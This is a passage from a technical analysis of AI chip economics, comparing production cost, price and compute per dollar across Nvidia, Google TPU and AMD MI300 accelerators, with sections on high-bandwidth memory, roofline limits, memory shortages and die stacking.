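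#### Compute per production dollar

Peak compute depends on the number format, so this comparison uses FP8, an eight-bit format that both chips support. SemiAnalysis' *B200 vs H100* lists 1,979 trillion operations per second for the H100 and 4,500 trillion for the B200, which is 2.27 times as many. Each of the B200's two dies contributes 2,250 trillion, 14 per cent more than the H100's single die, so most of the increase comes from the second die.

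The H100 provides 792 trillion operations per second for each $1,000 of production cost, and the B200 provides 703, or 11 per cent less. If Blackwell's dies had been no faster than Hopper's, the figure would have been 618, or 22 per cent less. Better die design therefore offset about half of the loss from adding the second die, its memory and its package.

The B200 may provide more or less compute per production dollar than the H100. At $5,700, the bottom of Epoch AI's published range for the B200, the two chips are equal, and at $7,300 the B200 is 22 per cent worse. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says Blackwell GPU to cost $30,000* reports estimates from an analyst at the financial firm Raymond James of about $3,100 for the H100 and $6,000 for the B200, which would put the B200 17 per cent ahead. The two sources differ mainly on the cost of the H100. An earlier Raymond James figure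 for that chip was $3,320, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Makes Nearly 1,000% Profit on H100 GPUs* said it was unclear what that covered. Epoch AI's public inputs are a reason to prefer its figure, but the safest reading is that compute per production dollar hardly changed. Neither set of estimates shows a gain close to the 2.27-fold increase on the specification sheet.

On Epoch AI's figures, the B200 costs about $160 more to make than the H100 for every 1,000 trillion operations per second. The main reason is packaging failures, which cost about $200 more on the B200 for the same computing speed. If packaging yield reached 95 per cent, the B200 would cost about $5,600 to make, and the two chips would cost the same per operation per second.

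#### One package or two

The H100 is an older design, so it isn't quite what Nvidia would have built instead of the B200. A closer alternative is a chip with one Blackwell die and half the B200's memory in its own package. With the same inputs, each chip would cost $450 for the die, $1,450 for memory, $360 for a small CoWoS-S package, $60 for failures and $250 for other parts. The total is $2,570 per chip, or $5,140 for two.

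Two dies packaged separately would together have the same peak compute and memory as a B200, which costs $6,400. Joining them in one package adds about $1,260, or 25 per cent, to the cost. At a packaging yield of 95 per cent, the difference falls to about $460, or 9 per cent. The extra money pays for the 10-terabyte-per-second link that lets software treat both dies as one processor. To justify its cost, the link has to save the buyer at least as much elsewhere.

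### What buyers pay

Judged by purchase price, Blackwell is clearly better value than Hopper. In 2024, Huang gave a price of $30,000 to $40,000 for a Blackwell GPU, though he later said the price would vary because Nvidia mostly sells complete systems. For the H100, Epoch AI uses $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. Huang's statement that Nvidia had sold four million Hopper GPUs for $100 billion implies an average of $25,000, close to the 2025 figure.

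The B200 has 2.27 times the eight-bit compute of the H100. At $35,000 for a B200 and $26,000 for an H100, the B200 provides 1.7 times as much compute per dollar. Rental prices give the same ratio. SemiAnalysis lists $2.07 an hour for the B200 and $1.55 for the H100, so the B200 costs 1.34 times as much to rent.

Production costs can't explain this gain, because they rose slightly per unit of compute. Dividing the price of each chip by its peak shows where the gain came from:

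| Per 1,000 trillion eight-bit operations per second | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Production cost | $1,260 | $1,420 |
| Nvidia's markup | $11,880 | $6,360 |
| Purchase price | $13,140 | $7,780 |

Nvidia makes about $28,600 on each B200, against about $23,500 on each H100, but the B200 provides more than twice the compute, so the markup per unit of compute is lower. Gross margin, the share of the price left after production cost, is about 82 per cent on the B200, down from about 90 per cent on the H100. Patel and colleagues put the H100's margin above 85 per cent.

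The lower markup is hard to attribute to packaging. Nvidia could have sold two single-die Blackwells for $17,500 each and given buyers the same peak compute per dollar. It could also have charged $59,000 for the B200 and matched the H100's price-performance. Production cost sets a lower limit on the price, but at margins above 80 per cent the price is far above that limit and depends on demand, competition and Nvidia's supply.

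#### Scores that mix number formats

Epoch AI rates the GB200 at 1.76 times the price-performance of an H100 at its 2025 price, and the GB300 at 2.33 times. Both are Blackwell GPUs sold in systems with Nvidia CPUs. The GB200 uses the B200, with a peak rating about 10 per cent higher, and the GB300 uses the B300, a later version also called Blackwell Ultra.

The GB200's advantage depends on which H100 price is used. An H100 bought in late 2023 scores 0.82 on the same scale, and the GB200 scores 2.15 times as high. Part of the apparent progress since 2023 comes from Nvidia cutting the H100's price, a cut that people leave out when they measure from launch prices.

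The scores also depend on how one counts operations in different formats. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in the format. In the specifications that Lockwood lists, the H100 does 989 trillion operations per second at sixteen bits and 1,979 trillion at eight, which gives a score of about 15,800 either way. The GB200 does about 5,000 trillion at eight bits and 10,000 trillion at four, which gives 40,000 either way, or 2.53 times the H100's score. Dividing 2.53 by 1.76 gives a price ratio of 1.44, or a price of about $37,300.

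The GB300 is different because Nvidia sped up only one number format. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* lists the same process, two dies and type of packaging as for the B200, but 15,000 trillion four-bit operations per second instead of 10,000 trillion. Nvidia made room for this by cutting eight-bit integer and 64-bit performance. The same table gives the B300 10,000 trillion operations per second in the eight-bit floating-point format, but that peak probably includes operations on zeros that the chip skips. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, treats the B300 as three times as fast at four bits as at eight, which implies 5,000 trillion. Epoch AI's score is also consistent with that lower figure.

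The GB300's four-bit peak gives 15,000 × 4 = 60,000, and a score of 2.33 then implies a price of about $42,300. With that price, the comparison with the H100 can come out in three quite different ways:

| Price-performance (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) | GB200 | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-bit operations on both chips | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Operations weighted by bits | 1.76 | 2.33 |
| Four-bit operations on Blackwell, eight-bit on the H100 | 3.52 | 4.66 |

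The GB300 costs more than the GB200, largely because it has more memory, but provides no more eight-bit compute, so it is worse value at eight bits. Its advantage in Epoch AI's ranking comes entirely from the four-bit format, which is unrelated to packaging.

Whether a buyer can use the four-bit format depends on the workload. As of December 2025, IFP found no sign that leading AI companies were training large models with four-bit arithmetic at scale, and noted that Hopper chips can store a model in four bits and calculate in eight. It estimated that the H200 had 70 per cent of the B300's price-performance at eight bits, which would make the B300 about 1.4 times as good, in line with the first row of the table. As more companies learn to use four-bit arithmetic, the buyer's gain will move towards the figures in the lower rows.

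Comparing chips in different number formats can also overstate the gain in compute per unit of silicon. Blackstein (2025), in a presentation for Nvidia, claimed four times as much compute per square millimetre as Hopper. Blackwell Ultra performs 15,000 trillion four-bit operations per second on 1,600 square millimetres of silicon, which does come to 3.9 times the H100's density at eight bits. When both chips are measured at eight bits, the ratio is 1.3.

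### Google's chips

Google designs its own AI processors, called TPUs (tensor processing units), and buys them from Broadcom, which completes the design and arranges manufacturing. The TPU v6e has one compute die, and the later v7 (Ironwood) has two. The v6e has the highest price-performance of the 24 chips that Epoch AI compares, at 5.88 times that of the H100. The v7's must therefore be lower, which at first seems to be evidence against the second die.

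According to Google's specifications, the v6e has 32 gigabytes of memory and performs 1,836 trillion eight-bit operations per second, while the v7 has 192 gigabytes and performs 4,614 trillion. Epoch AI estimates that Google pays about $4,100 for a v6e and $12,000 for a v7. The v7 has 2.5 times the compute at 2.9 times the estimated price, and its score is about 5.05, 14 per cent below the v6e's.

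The drop may not be real, because the price ranges are wide ($3,400 to $5,000 for the v6e and $9,800 to $14,700 for the v7) and a modest error in either could make the v7 the better value. Epoch AI cites a semiconductor research firm that puts the v7 at $8,000 and the v6e at $4,000, which would make the v7 about 25 per cent better value. Two other reports put the v7 at $12,000 and $13,000, which supports the higher estimate.

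If the drop is real, memory is the more likely cause. Production cost rises from $1,600–1,900 for the v6e to $4,600–5,500 for the v7, a difference of about $3,300 between the midpoints. At $15 per gigabyte, the extra 160 gigabytes cost $2,400, or nearly three-quarters of the increase. The second die can't cost nearly as much. Even if both of the v7's dies filled the lithography field, they would cost about $540 each, assuming a 3-nanometre wafer costs $20,000 and the yield is 60 per cent.

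Memory also grew much faster than compute. The v6e has about 17 gigabytes for every 1,000 trillion operations per second, and the v7 has 42. At the v6e's ratio, the v7 would need only 80 gigabytes and would cost about $1,700 less to make. If Broadcom's margin stayed the same, Google would pay about $8,000 and the chip would score around 7.6, well above the v6e. But it would be worse for many purposes, because a processor short of memory often can't reach its peak speed.

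The v7's closer predecessor is the v5p, not the v6e. Epoch AI describes the v6e as a low-cost chip for running models, while the v7 follows the v5p in a line of larger chips for training. According to Google's specifications, the v5p performs 918 trillion eight-bit operations a second and has 95 gigabytes of memory. Google paid about $6,000 for it. The v7 has five times the compute and twice the memory at twice the price, so it provides 2.5 times the compute per dollar. Google also moved to a 3-nanometre process and changed the design when it added the second die, so neither this gain nor the apparent drop from the v6e shows how much the second die contributed.

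#### Taking out the designer's margin

Google's lead over Nvidia depends largely on which price is used for each company's chips. Nvidia sells to outside customers, so Epoch AI uses the market price, which includes Nvidia's profit. Google has mostly kept its TPUs for its own work and its cloud service, so the comparison uses what Google pays Broadcom. That price includes Broadcom's gross margin of about 60 per cent, at which a chip that costs $1,000 to produce sells for $2,500. At Nvidia's margin on the H100, a chip with the same production cost would sell for more than $10,000.

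Using production cost for every chip removes both companies' margins:

| Chip | Dies | Price | Compute per dollar of price (H100 = 1) | Production cost | Compute per dollar of production cost (H100 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | $26,000 | 1.0 | $2,500 | 1.0 |
| B200 | 2 | $35,000 | 1.7 | $6,400 | 0.9 |
| TPU v6e | 1 | $4,100 | 5.9 | $1,750 | 1.3 |
| TPU v7 | 2 | $12,000 | 5.1 | $5,050 | 1.2 |

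The four chips differ by a factor of about six in compute per dollar of price, but by only about 1.5 in compute per dollar of production cost. The v6e provides nearly six times as much compute as the H100 per dollar of price, but only about a third more per dollar of production cost. The H100 also moves ahead of the B200 when measured by production cost. Each production cost could be off by perhaps 20 per cent, which makes the order within the last column unreliable but not the narrow spread.

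Nvidia's B200 and Google's TPU v7 each have two compute dies and 192 gigabytes of memory, and each can perform about 4,500 trillion eight-bit operations per second. The B200 costs about a quarter more to make, but its price is nearly three times the v7's.

The production cost of a chip excludes the cost of designing it. Huang said Nvidia had spent more than $10 billion on designing its recent GPUs. Spread over five million Blackwell chips, that would add about $2,000 to each. Google also pays engineers to design TPUs, and neither the v7's price nor its production cost in the table includes those design costs. Outside buyers may not be able to get a v7 for the $12,000 that Google pays. Google and Broadcom have begun to sell TPUs directly, but Epoch AI's data doesn't yet include those sales, and the prices will presumably include a profit for Google.

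Buyers pay for Nvidia's margin as well as the silicon. Those who moved from the H100 to the B200 got about 70 per cent more eight-bit compute per dollar. On Epoch AI's cost estimates, all of that gain came from Nvidia's smaller markup on each unit of compute.

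## High-bandwidth memory placed beside the processor

The high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in a B200 costs about three times as much as its two processor dies. Because memory performs no arithmetic, replacing HBM with the cheaper memory used in graphics cards would increase peak compute per dollar. But a processor that has to wait for data delivers much less than its peak, so Nvidia has increased HBM from 80 gigabytes on the H100 to 288 on the B300. Whether the extra expense lowers the cost of useful computation depends on how much waiting it prevents.

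### How HBM is built

HBM is made of ordinary DRAM, the working memory in nearly every computer. The manufacturer thins the memory dies, runs metal-filled holes through them and stacks eight or twelve on a base die that handles communication with the processor. Every layer has to work, so if each of twelve bonds succeeds 99 per cent of the time, only 89 per cent of stacks succeed.

The B200 uses HBM3E, the generation before the current HBM4. Each of its eight stacks has 1,024 data wires, or 8,192 in all. SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* lists the B200's memory bandwidth as 8 terabytes per second, or about 7.8 gigabits per second per wire. GDDR7, the memory on recent graphics cards, has far fewer wires and runs them faster. Each GDDR7 part has 32 wires at about 28 gigabits per second, so a top graphics card with 16 parts has a bandwidth of 1.8 terabytes per second. Matching the B200's bandwidth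 would take more than 70 parts, all close to the processor.

HBM needs an interposer because it has so many wires. A stack is roughly 11 millimetres wide, so 1,024 wires side by side would have about 11 micrometres each. Wires on a circuit board need about ten times as much room. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), conventional packaging in general cannot provide the dense, short connections that modern AI chips need. Choosing HBM therefore means paying for advanced packaging too.

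### The roofline rule

A simple rule estimates how much a processor loses by waiting for memory:

delivered compute = the smaller of (peak compute) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

Operations per byte is the amount of arithmetic the processor does for each byte it fetches from memory. On a graph, delivered compute rises with operations per byte and then flattens at the processor's peak, a roof-like shape that gives the roofline model its name. The model gives an upper limit, since real programs lose time in other ways too.

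The B200 has a peak of 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second and a memory bandwidth of 8 terabytes per second. Dividing the first by the second gives 281 operations per byte. Work that needs at least that many can reach the peak, and memory bandwidth limits the speed of anything that needs fewer.

Most of the arithmetic in a training step is matrix multiplication. Suppose the chip multiplies two 8,192 by 8,192 matrices, one holding model weights and the other holding data for 8,192 tokens. That takes 2 × 8,192³ operations, or 1.1 trillion. Reading both matrices and writing the result moves 3 × 8,192² numbers of two bytes each, or 403 megabytes. The chip therefore does 2,731 operations per byte moved, nearly ten times the ratio it needs to reach its peak speed, so faster memory would not speed up this multiplication.

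Text generation is very different because a language model produces one token at a time, and the processor has to read all of the model's weights for each token. It uses each two-byte weight for one multiplication and one addition, which is one operation per byte. *Memory-Bound Inference*, a set of technical notes, calculates that an H100 running a model with 7 billion parameters takes 4.2 milliseconds to read the 14 gigabytes of weights at 3.35 terabytes per second, which limits it to about 238 tokens per second. At the H100's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations per second, the arithmetic would take only 0.014 milliseconds. A B200 could produce about 570 tokens per second, entirely because of its faster memory, and would still use less than half a per cent of its peak arithmetic rate.

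#### Serving many users at once

Operators avoid much of this waste by generating text for many users together. The processor reads each weight once and uses it for every conversation in the batch, so 100 conversations would bring the figure to about 100 operations per byte if the processor had to read only weights.

The chip also has to read a record of each conversation, called the KV cache, which users can't share. For Meta's Llama 2 7B, the cache takes about half a megabyte per token, or 2.1 gigabytes for a conversation of 4,096 tokens. SemiAnalysis lists 180 gigabytes of memory for the B200, slightly less than the 192 in Epoch AI's cost model. After the weights are loaded, 77 such conversations fit in the 180 gigabytes. Generating the next token in all of them means reading 179 gigabytes, and the chip does only about 7 operations per byte it reads.

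| Work on a B200, 16-bit numbers | Operations per byte | Limit set by memory (trillion operations per second) | Delivered compute (trillion operations per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large matrix multiplication in training | 2,731 | 21,800 | 2,250 |
| Generating text, 1 conversation | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Generating text, 77 long conversations | 7 | 55 | 55 |

Newer models have much smaller caches per token, but users also give them much longer texts. The texts are especially long for agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps and add to the record as they go. According to SemiAnalysis, long conversations fill HBM and force operators to move parts of the cache to slower memory or disks.

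Before generating text, a model has to read the prompt, a stage called prefill. It can process all the prompt's tokens together, so prefill looks more like training than like text generation. In 2025 Nvidia announced Rubin CPX, a chip for prefill that uses GDDR7 instead of HBM. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) cites Rubin CPX as an early sign of specialisation and argues that agents' tasks vary widely in how much compute they need for each unit of memory bandwidth and capacity. If so, no single amount of HBM suits all of these tasks.

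### When HBM pays for itself

Suppose a chip with cheaper memory costs C and delivers D operations per second. If using HBM and its packaging instead multiplies the cost by c and the delivered compute by t, compute per dollar changes from D/C to tD/(cC). HBM therefore makes compute cheaper when t is greater than c.

Nvidia's H200 comes close to this test because it keeps the H100's processor die but has 1.43 times the memory bandwidth and 1.76 times the capacity. Using the production costs given earlier, about $2,500 for the H100 and $3,480 for the H200, c is 1.39, so peak compute per production dollar fell by 28 per cent. But according to Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an article from a venture capital firm, the H200 has up to 1.9 times the H100's throughput on Llama 70B, a model ten times the size of the one above. If t is 1.9, each production dollar buys 37 per cent more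 work.

Wing attributes this gain to bandwidth, but bandwidth alone would give a factor of at most 1.43, barely enough to cover the cost. Memory capacity probably accounts for the rest. With eight-bit weights, the model takes up 70 gigabytes, leaving 10 gigabytes for conversations on an H100 and 71 on an H200.

#### HBM against graphics memory

The H200 shows the value of adding HBM to a chip that already has some, but comparing HBM with ordinary graphics memory requires a hypothetical chip. The one-die Blackwell from the previous section, with 96 gigabytes of HBM at 4 terabytes per second, would cost $2,570 to make. If Nvidia instead put the same die in an ordinary $50 package with 96 gigabytes of GDDR7 at 1.8 terabytes per second, the die would still cost $450 and the other parts $250. At an assumed $5 per gigabyte, the memory would cost $480, bringing the total to $1,230.

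HBM then multiplies the production cost by 2.09. In text generation limited by bandwidth, it multiplies delivered compute by 4 ÷ 1.8, or 2.22, so compute per dollar of production cost rises by only 6 per cent. HBM provides this advantage only if GDDR7 costs more than about $4.20 per gigabyte.

For the large training multiplication, t would be exactly 1. Real training also includes steps that do little arithmetic, such as rescaling the results of each multiplication. A multiplication followed by one such step, which reads and writes every result once, takes 1.04 milliseconds with HBM and 1.13 with GDDR7. That makes t about 1.08, far below the 2.09 that HBM needs.

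Training doesn't always involve such large matrices, though. When a company spreads the work over thousands of chips, each may handle only a small piece. With 512 tokens instead of 8,192, the multiplication does 455 operations per byte. That is enough for the HBM version to reach its peak but too few for the GDDR7 version, so t rises to 1.37. Reinforcement learning, in which a model generates large amounts of text during training, raises t further.

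#### Counting the rest of the data centre

Production cost is a severe test of HBM, because a faster chip also makes better use of everything around it. If the chip with cheaper memory accounts for a share s of total cost of ownership, and its price rises in line with its production cost, HBM multiplies the total by:

1 + s × (c − 1)

With c at 2.09, total cost rises by a factor of 1.54 if s is one half and 1.27 if s is one quarter. HBM now clearly pays for itself in text generation, where t is 2.22, and if s is one quarter it also pays for itself in training with small matrices. In training with large matrices, it still costs more than it saves unless the chip makes up less than about 7 per cent of total cost. Operators who buy one kind of chip for both jobs will accept that loss if they generate enough text.

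Extra memory capacity can improve performance per dollar by more than bandwidth and peak compute would suggest. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* compares two racks with the same memory bandwidth. The GB300 has 1.5 times the memory capacity and 1.5 times the four-bit compute of the GB200, at 1.20 times the hourly cost. Dividing 1.5 by 1.20 gives an expected gain of at most 1.25 times the performance per dollar. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a very large model, SemiAnalysis measured up to 2.31 times. It attributes the larger gain to the extra memory, which allowed a way of dividing the model between chips that did not fit on the GB200.

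That result is an extreme case. GamesBeat's *Nvidia Blackwell Ultra sets reasoning records in MLPerf debut* reports Nvidia's own figure of up to 1.4 times the throughput on an earlier DeepSeek model. At the same hourly costs, that would be 17 per cent more throughput per dollar. Extra memory capacity is worth much more when it lets an operator run a model more efficiently than when the model already fits comfortably.

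### What AI chip designers spend on memory

Epoch AI estimates that memory makes up a growing share of component costs in the chips that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design. It gives two ranges for each component's share. The narrower range allows for error in that component's cost. The wider range assumes that the component's cost is at one extreme and the costs of all the others are at the opposite extreme.

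| Component | Early 2024 | Narrow range | Wide range | Late 2025 | Narrow range | Wide range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 52% | 48–56% | 42–62% | 63% | 60–67% | 54–73% |
| Packaging | 19% | 14–24% | 12–27% | 15% | 11–19% | 9–22% |
| Logic | 14% | 12–17% | 10–20% | 13% | 10–16% | 9–19% |
| Other parts | 15% | 13–18% | 11–21% | 10% | 8–10% | 7–12% |

The rise in memory's share is fairly secure, because its narrow ranges don't overlap. The fall in packaging's share could be an artefact of the estimates, since its narrow ranges do overlap. These shares are quarterly, and Epoch AI considers its annual figures more reliable. The shares also cover only the chip itself, not servers, networks or buildings.

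Packaging's share fell, but designers didn't necessarily spend less on it, because total spending on components rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025. HBM accounted for some $20 billion of the increase. HBM is unusable without an interposer, so it makes sense to count memory and packaging together. Their combined share of component spending rose from 71 to 78 per cent, though neither does any arithmetic.

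### How much of the price is scarcity

Through 2025, designers spent more on memory largely because each chip had more of it. In 2026, the price per gigabyte began to matter more. Epoch AI describes all three HBM manufacturers (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) as effectively sold out, and says customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* quotes a Micron executive who called the shortage "the most significant disconnect between demand and supply" in his 25 years in the industry.

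Manufacturers do not publish what a memory stack costs to make, but reported prices suggest an upper limit. *漲逾150%！韓媒：三星HBM4對輝達供應價格看齊SK海力士* (陳, 2025) relays South Korean reports that SK Hynix charged Nvidia in the mid-$300s for a twelve-layer stack of HBM3E and agreed on a price in the mid-$500s for HBM4. Production cost rose by about 30 per cent. If the prices were $350 and $550, the increase was $200. SK Hynix presumably wasn't selling HBM3E at a loss, so a stack cost at most $350 to make, and a 30 per cent rise would add at most $105. Higher production costs therefore explain at most about half of the price increase. If HBM3E cost half its price to make, they explain only about a quarter.

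These prices also cast some doubt on the B200 estimate. A twelve-layer stack of HBM3E holds 36 gigabytes, so at $350 it costs less than $10 per gigabyte, while Epoch AI assumes $14 to $17. At $10, the B200's memory would cost about $1,900 instead of $2,900 and the whole chip about $5,200, though memory would still be the most expensive part.

A rise in the price of an unchanged product is clearer evidence of scarcity. In November 2025, Samsung's HBM3E sold for around $200 a stack. By October 2026, according to The Tribune's *Samsung’s HBM prices tipped to more than double in 2027* (2026), the price was about $1.50 per gigabit, or about $432 for a stack of the same size. Part of that increase is a recovery, because Samsung had sold some HBM3E cheaply while it waited for customers to approve it.

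Samsung has reportedly asked for a price in the mid-to-high $4 range per gigabit for HBM4 in 2027. At $4.50, a 36-gigabyte stack would cost about $1,300, compared with the price of about $550 that SK Hynix agreed for 2026. Based on the limit above, SK Hynix can make an HBM4 stack for $455 or less, so at least 65 per cent of a $1,300 price would be margin. Samsung's costs may be higher, since only about half of its early HBM4 output worked. Final contract prices may be lower than these asking prices, but the research firm TrendForce expects the average price of HBM to rise by 121 per cent in 2027. Part of that rise comes from the shift to newer, more expensive kinds.

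Not all of the margin is specific to HBM. Manufacturers make HBM and ordinary DRAM in the same factories, and The Tribune reports that in early 2026 a wafer of DDR5 server memory began to bring in more revenue than a wafer of HBM. A manufacturer that keeps making HBM gives up DDR5 sales and wants an HBM price that makes up for them. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia to raise AI server prices by more than 15%* puts the rise in server DRAM contract prices at 53 to 58 per cent in the second quarter of 2026.

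The shortage therefore also raises the cost of the alternative. In the one-die example, HBM at $36 per gigabyte would bring the chip to about $4,640. With the same bandwidth as before, HBM would pay for itself in text generation only if GDDR7 cost more than about $14 per gigabyte. But HBM4 has twice as many data wires per stack, and if it doubled the bandwidth, t would be 4.4 and HBM would pay for itself even if GDDR7 cost $5 per gigabyte.

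Buyers are starting to pay for the shortage. Korea JoongAng Daily relays a report that Nvidia will charge more than 15 per cent extra for AI servers shipped from early 2027. For a chip with 288 gigabytes of memory, a rise in the memory price from $1.50 to $4.50 per gigabit adds about $6,900, or 16 per cent of the $42,300 that Epoch AI's figures imply for a GB300. Memory prices could plausibly account for the whole increase, though the comparison is approximate because servers also contain a lot of ordinary DRAM.

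### Why inference capacity grew faster than compute

In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported that capacity for agentic inference (running models as agents) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while eight-bit compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold. The first figure comes from an index that includes memory and communication between chips as well as operations per second. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a 1.77-fold rise in inference capacity per unit of peak compute.

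More memory bandwidth per unit of compute seems an obvious explanation. Since 2022, total compute capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year, according to Epoch AI, and its series for total memory bandwidth has grown about 4.1 times a year. If the same difference held in the latest year, bandwidth would explain a factor of 1.24 and leave 1.43 unexplained. But Nvidia's specifications suggest that bandwidth explains less than that:

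| Chip | Peak eight-bit compute (trillion operations per second) | Bandwidth per 1,000 trillion operations per second | Capacity per 1,000 trillion operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | 1.7 TB/s | 40 GB |
| H200 | 1,979 | 2.4 TB/s | 71 GB |
| GB200 | 5,000 | 1.6 TB/s | 37 GB |
| GB300 | 5,000 | 1.6 TB/s | 56 GB |

Nvidia increased bandwidth and compute about equally between the H100 and the GB300, and the H200 has more bandwidth per operation than either of its successors. A shift towards Blackwell would therefore not have raised bandwidth per unit of compute. Memory capacity is a more likely explanation, since the GB300 has 1.5 times as much as the GB200. If the GB300 had completely replaced the GB200 within the year, and inference had improved in proportion to memory capacity, memory would explain a factor of 1.5 out of 1.77.

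This complete switch did not happen, because older chips stay in use for years. If chips like the GB300 instead went from 10 to 50 per cent of all compute, and the rest resembled the GB200, average memory capacity per unit of compute would rise by a factor of only 1.19. That leaves a factor of 1.49 for other causes. Capacity could contribute more than this if it often allowed better ways of dividing up a model, as in SemiAnalysis' best case.

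Two other changes could explain much of the rest. Nvidia's NVL72 racks connect 72 chips over fast links, while the standard H100 server connects eight, so a large model can spread over many more chips without slowing down as much. Four-bit numbers take half the memory of eight-bit ones, so a chip can read twice as many weights per second from the same HBM. Neither change raises eight-bit peak compute, so both would widen the gap even if no chip had gained memory.

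## AMD's Instinct MI300 and the stacking of processor dies

AMD stacks processor dies in its Instinct MI300 series of AI and supercomputer chips, as memory makers stack dies to build HBM. This fits more silicon over the same area of interposer, so a chip can become more powerful without a larger package. Stacking lowers the cost of compute only if the extra layer costs less than the silicon it replaces.

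### How AMD assembles the chip

The AI version, the MI300X, has three levels. A silicon interposer lies at the bottom. Four base dies sit on it, each with two compute dies on top, and eight stacks of HBM surround them. According to AMD's white paper, TSMC makes the eight compute dies on a 5-nanometre process and the four base dies on a 6-nanometre one. The base dies together hold 256 megabytes of cache, the memory controllers, and the links to other chips. TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart, describes the same arrangement in its *AMD Instinct MI300X Processor Floorplan Analysis*.

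*AMD MI300* (Patel, Cozma and Wong, 2023) estimates that each compute die measures about 115 square millimetres and each base die about 370. Tom's Hardware's *ISSCC 2026* (2026), a report from a chip design conference, gives 110 for the compute die. By the first estimates, the eight compute dies total 920 square millimetres and sit on four base dies totalling 1,480. TSMC joins the two layers by hybrid bonding, which connects copper pads directly instead of using solder bumps.

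The MI350 series, released in 2025, still has eight compute dies, but TSMC now makes them on a 3-nanometre process. Two larger base dies, still made at 6 nanometres, replace the previous four. Peak eight-bit compute rose 1.9-fold, to 5,000 trillion operations per second in the fastest version, though each compute die is no bigger than before. Tom's Hardware's *AMD announces MI350X and MI355X AI GPUs* reports only 21 per cent more transistors. The MI300X was already stacked, so the gain came from the newer process and redesigned arithmetic circuits.

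### What stacking saves

AMD saves money by making the base dies on an older process. The die yield assumed for the B200 implies about 0.07 defects per square centimetre. At that defect density and the same wafer price, the MI300X's eight compute dies cost about $280. The four base dies are made at 6 nanometres, which belongs to the same process family as 7 nanometres, and they cost about $315 at the 7-nanometre silicon price in the CATCH cost model. If TSMC made them at 5 nanometres and their circuits did not shrink, they would cost about $580, so the older process saves roughly $270 per chip.

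In its MI350 white paper, AMD justifies the 6-nanometre base dies with the same reasoning it applied to its EPYC processors. Those processors have their dies side by side, so the saving from using an older process doesn't depend on stacking. That saving may also be shrinking. AMD makes the cache dies of the MI455X, the 2026 successor, on a 3-nanometre process, only one generation behind the 2-nanometre compute dies.

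Stacking also saves interposer area. The MI300X's interposer covers 3.5 reticle fields, which Patel and colleagues describe as a record at the time. Placing the compute dies beside the base dies would have added more than one field. At $12,000 per wafer, the figure used for the H100's packaging, the extra area would cost at least $160. Making the chip possible to build was probably a bigger benefit than this saving.

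#### Shorter wires

Hybrid bonding provides 12,000 to 30,000 connections per square millimetre between stacked dies, compared with 500 to 800 between dies placed side by side, according to *Enabling Heterogenous Integration Through Chiplet Architectures*, a presentation for AMD (Dhavaleswarapu, 2024). Shorter connections also use less energy. The presentation puts side-by-side links at 0.2 to 0.3 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per bit.

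Stacking the dies saves little power compared with what the whole chip uses. The MI300X's cache can send 17.2 terabytes, or about 138 trillion bits, per second to the compute dies. Side-by-side links would use 28 to 41 watts to carry that traffic. *AI Accelerators for Large Language Model Inference* (2025) lists the chip's power as 750 watts, so even if vertical links used no energy, stacking would save at most 5.5 per cent of the chip's power on this traffic.

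Data on a different base die still has to travel sideways to reach a compute die. *Dissecting How Die Scaling Breaks GPU Fine-grained Scheduling* (2026) measured how long an MI300X compute die waits for data from memory and found three distinct levels of delay. That fits the layout, in which data may come from the base die beneath the compute die, from a neighbouring base die or from the one diagonally opposite, two links away.

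AMD reduced this sideways traffic in the MI350 by splitting the base layer into fewer dies. Tom's Hardware reports that AMD claims 1.3 times as much memory bandwidth per watt, partly because data crosses between dies less often. AMD estimated its efficiency figures before it had any finished chips to test. Larger base dies also lose more silicon to defects. If each is as big as two of the old ones, the base layer costs about $440 instead of $315 on the assumptions above. AMD apparently thought the better wiring was worth the extra cost.

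### Why the silicon does not get cheaper

Each layer of a stacked processor is made on a separate wafer that goes through the full series of manufacturing steps. A chip with twice as many layers of the same size needs twice as much processed silicon, plus the work of joining the layers. Flash memory makers instead build many layers on one wafer and etch holes through them together, so the layers share processing steps.

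The table uses the same assumptions about wafers and defects to compare the MI300X with Nvidia's chips, whose processor dies lie in a single layer. The row for the MI355X, the fastest version of the MI350, is based on a price of $20,000 for a 3-nanometre wafer.

| Chip | Processor layers | Cost of processor silicon | Peak eight-bit compute (trillion operations per second) | Silicon cost per 1,000 trillion operations per second |
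|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | $470 | 1,979 | $240 |
| B200 | 1 | $900 | 4,500 | $200 |
| MI300X | 2 | $595 | 2,615 | $230 |
| MI355X | 2 | $750 | 5,000 | $150 |

The MI300X and the H100 are practically equal, although only the MI300X is stacked. The MI300X has five times as much cache as the H100, which adds to its cost without raising its peak performance, but its smaller dies and cheaper base process reduce the cost. The MI355X is well ahead of both, but it has the same two layers as the MI300X and uses a newer process for its compute dies. These figures exclude the cost of bonding, which applies only to the stacked chips.

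### Failed bonds

If each bond succeeds 98 per cent of the time, the chance that all eight compute dies bond successfully is 0.98 to the eighth power, or 85 per cent.

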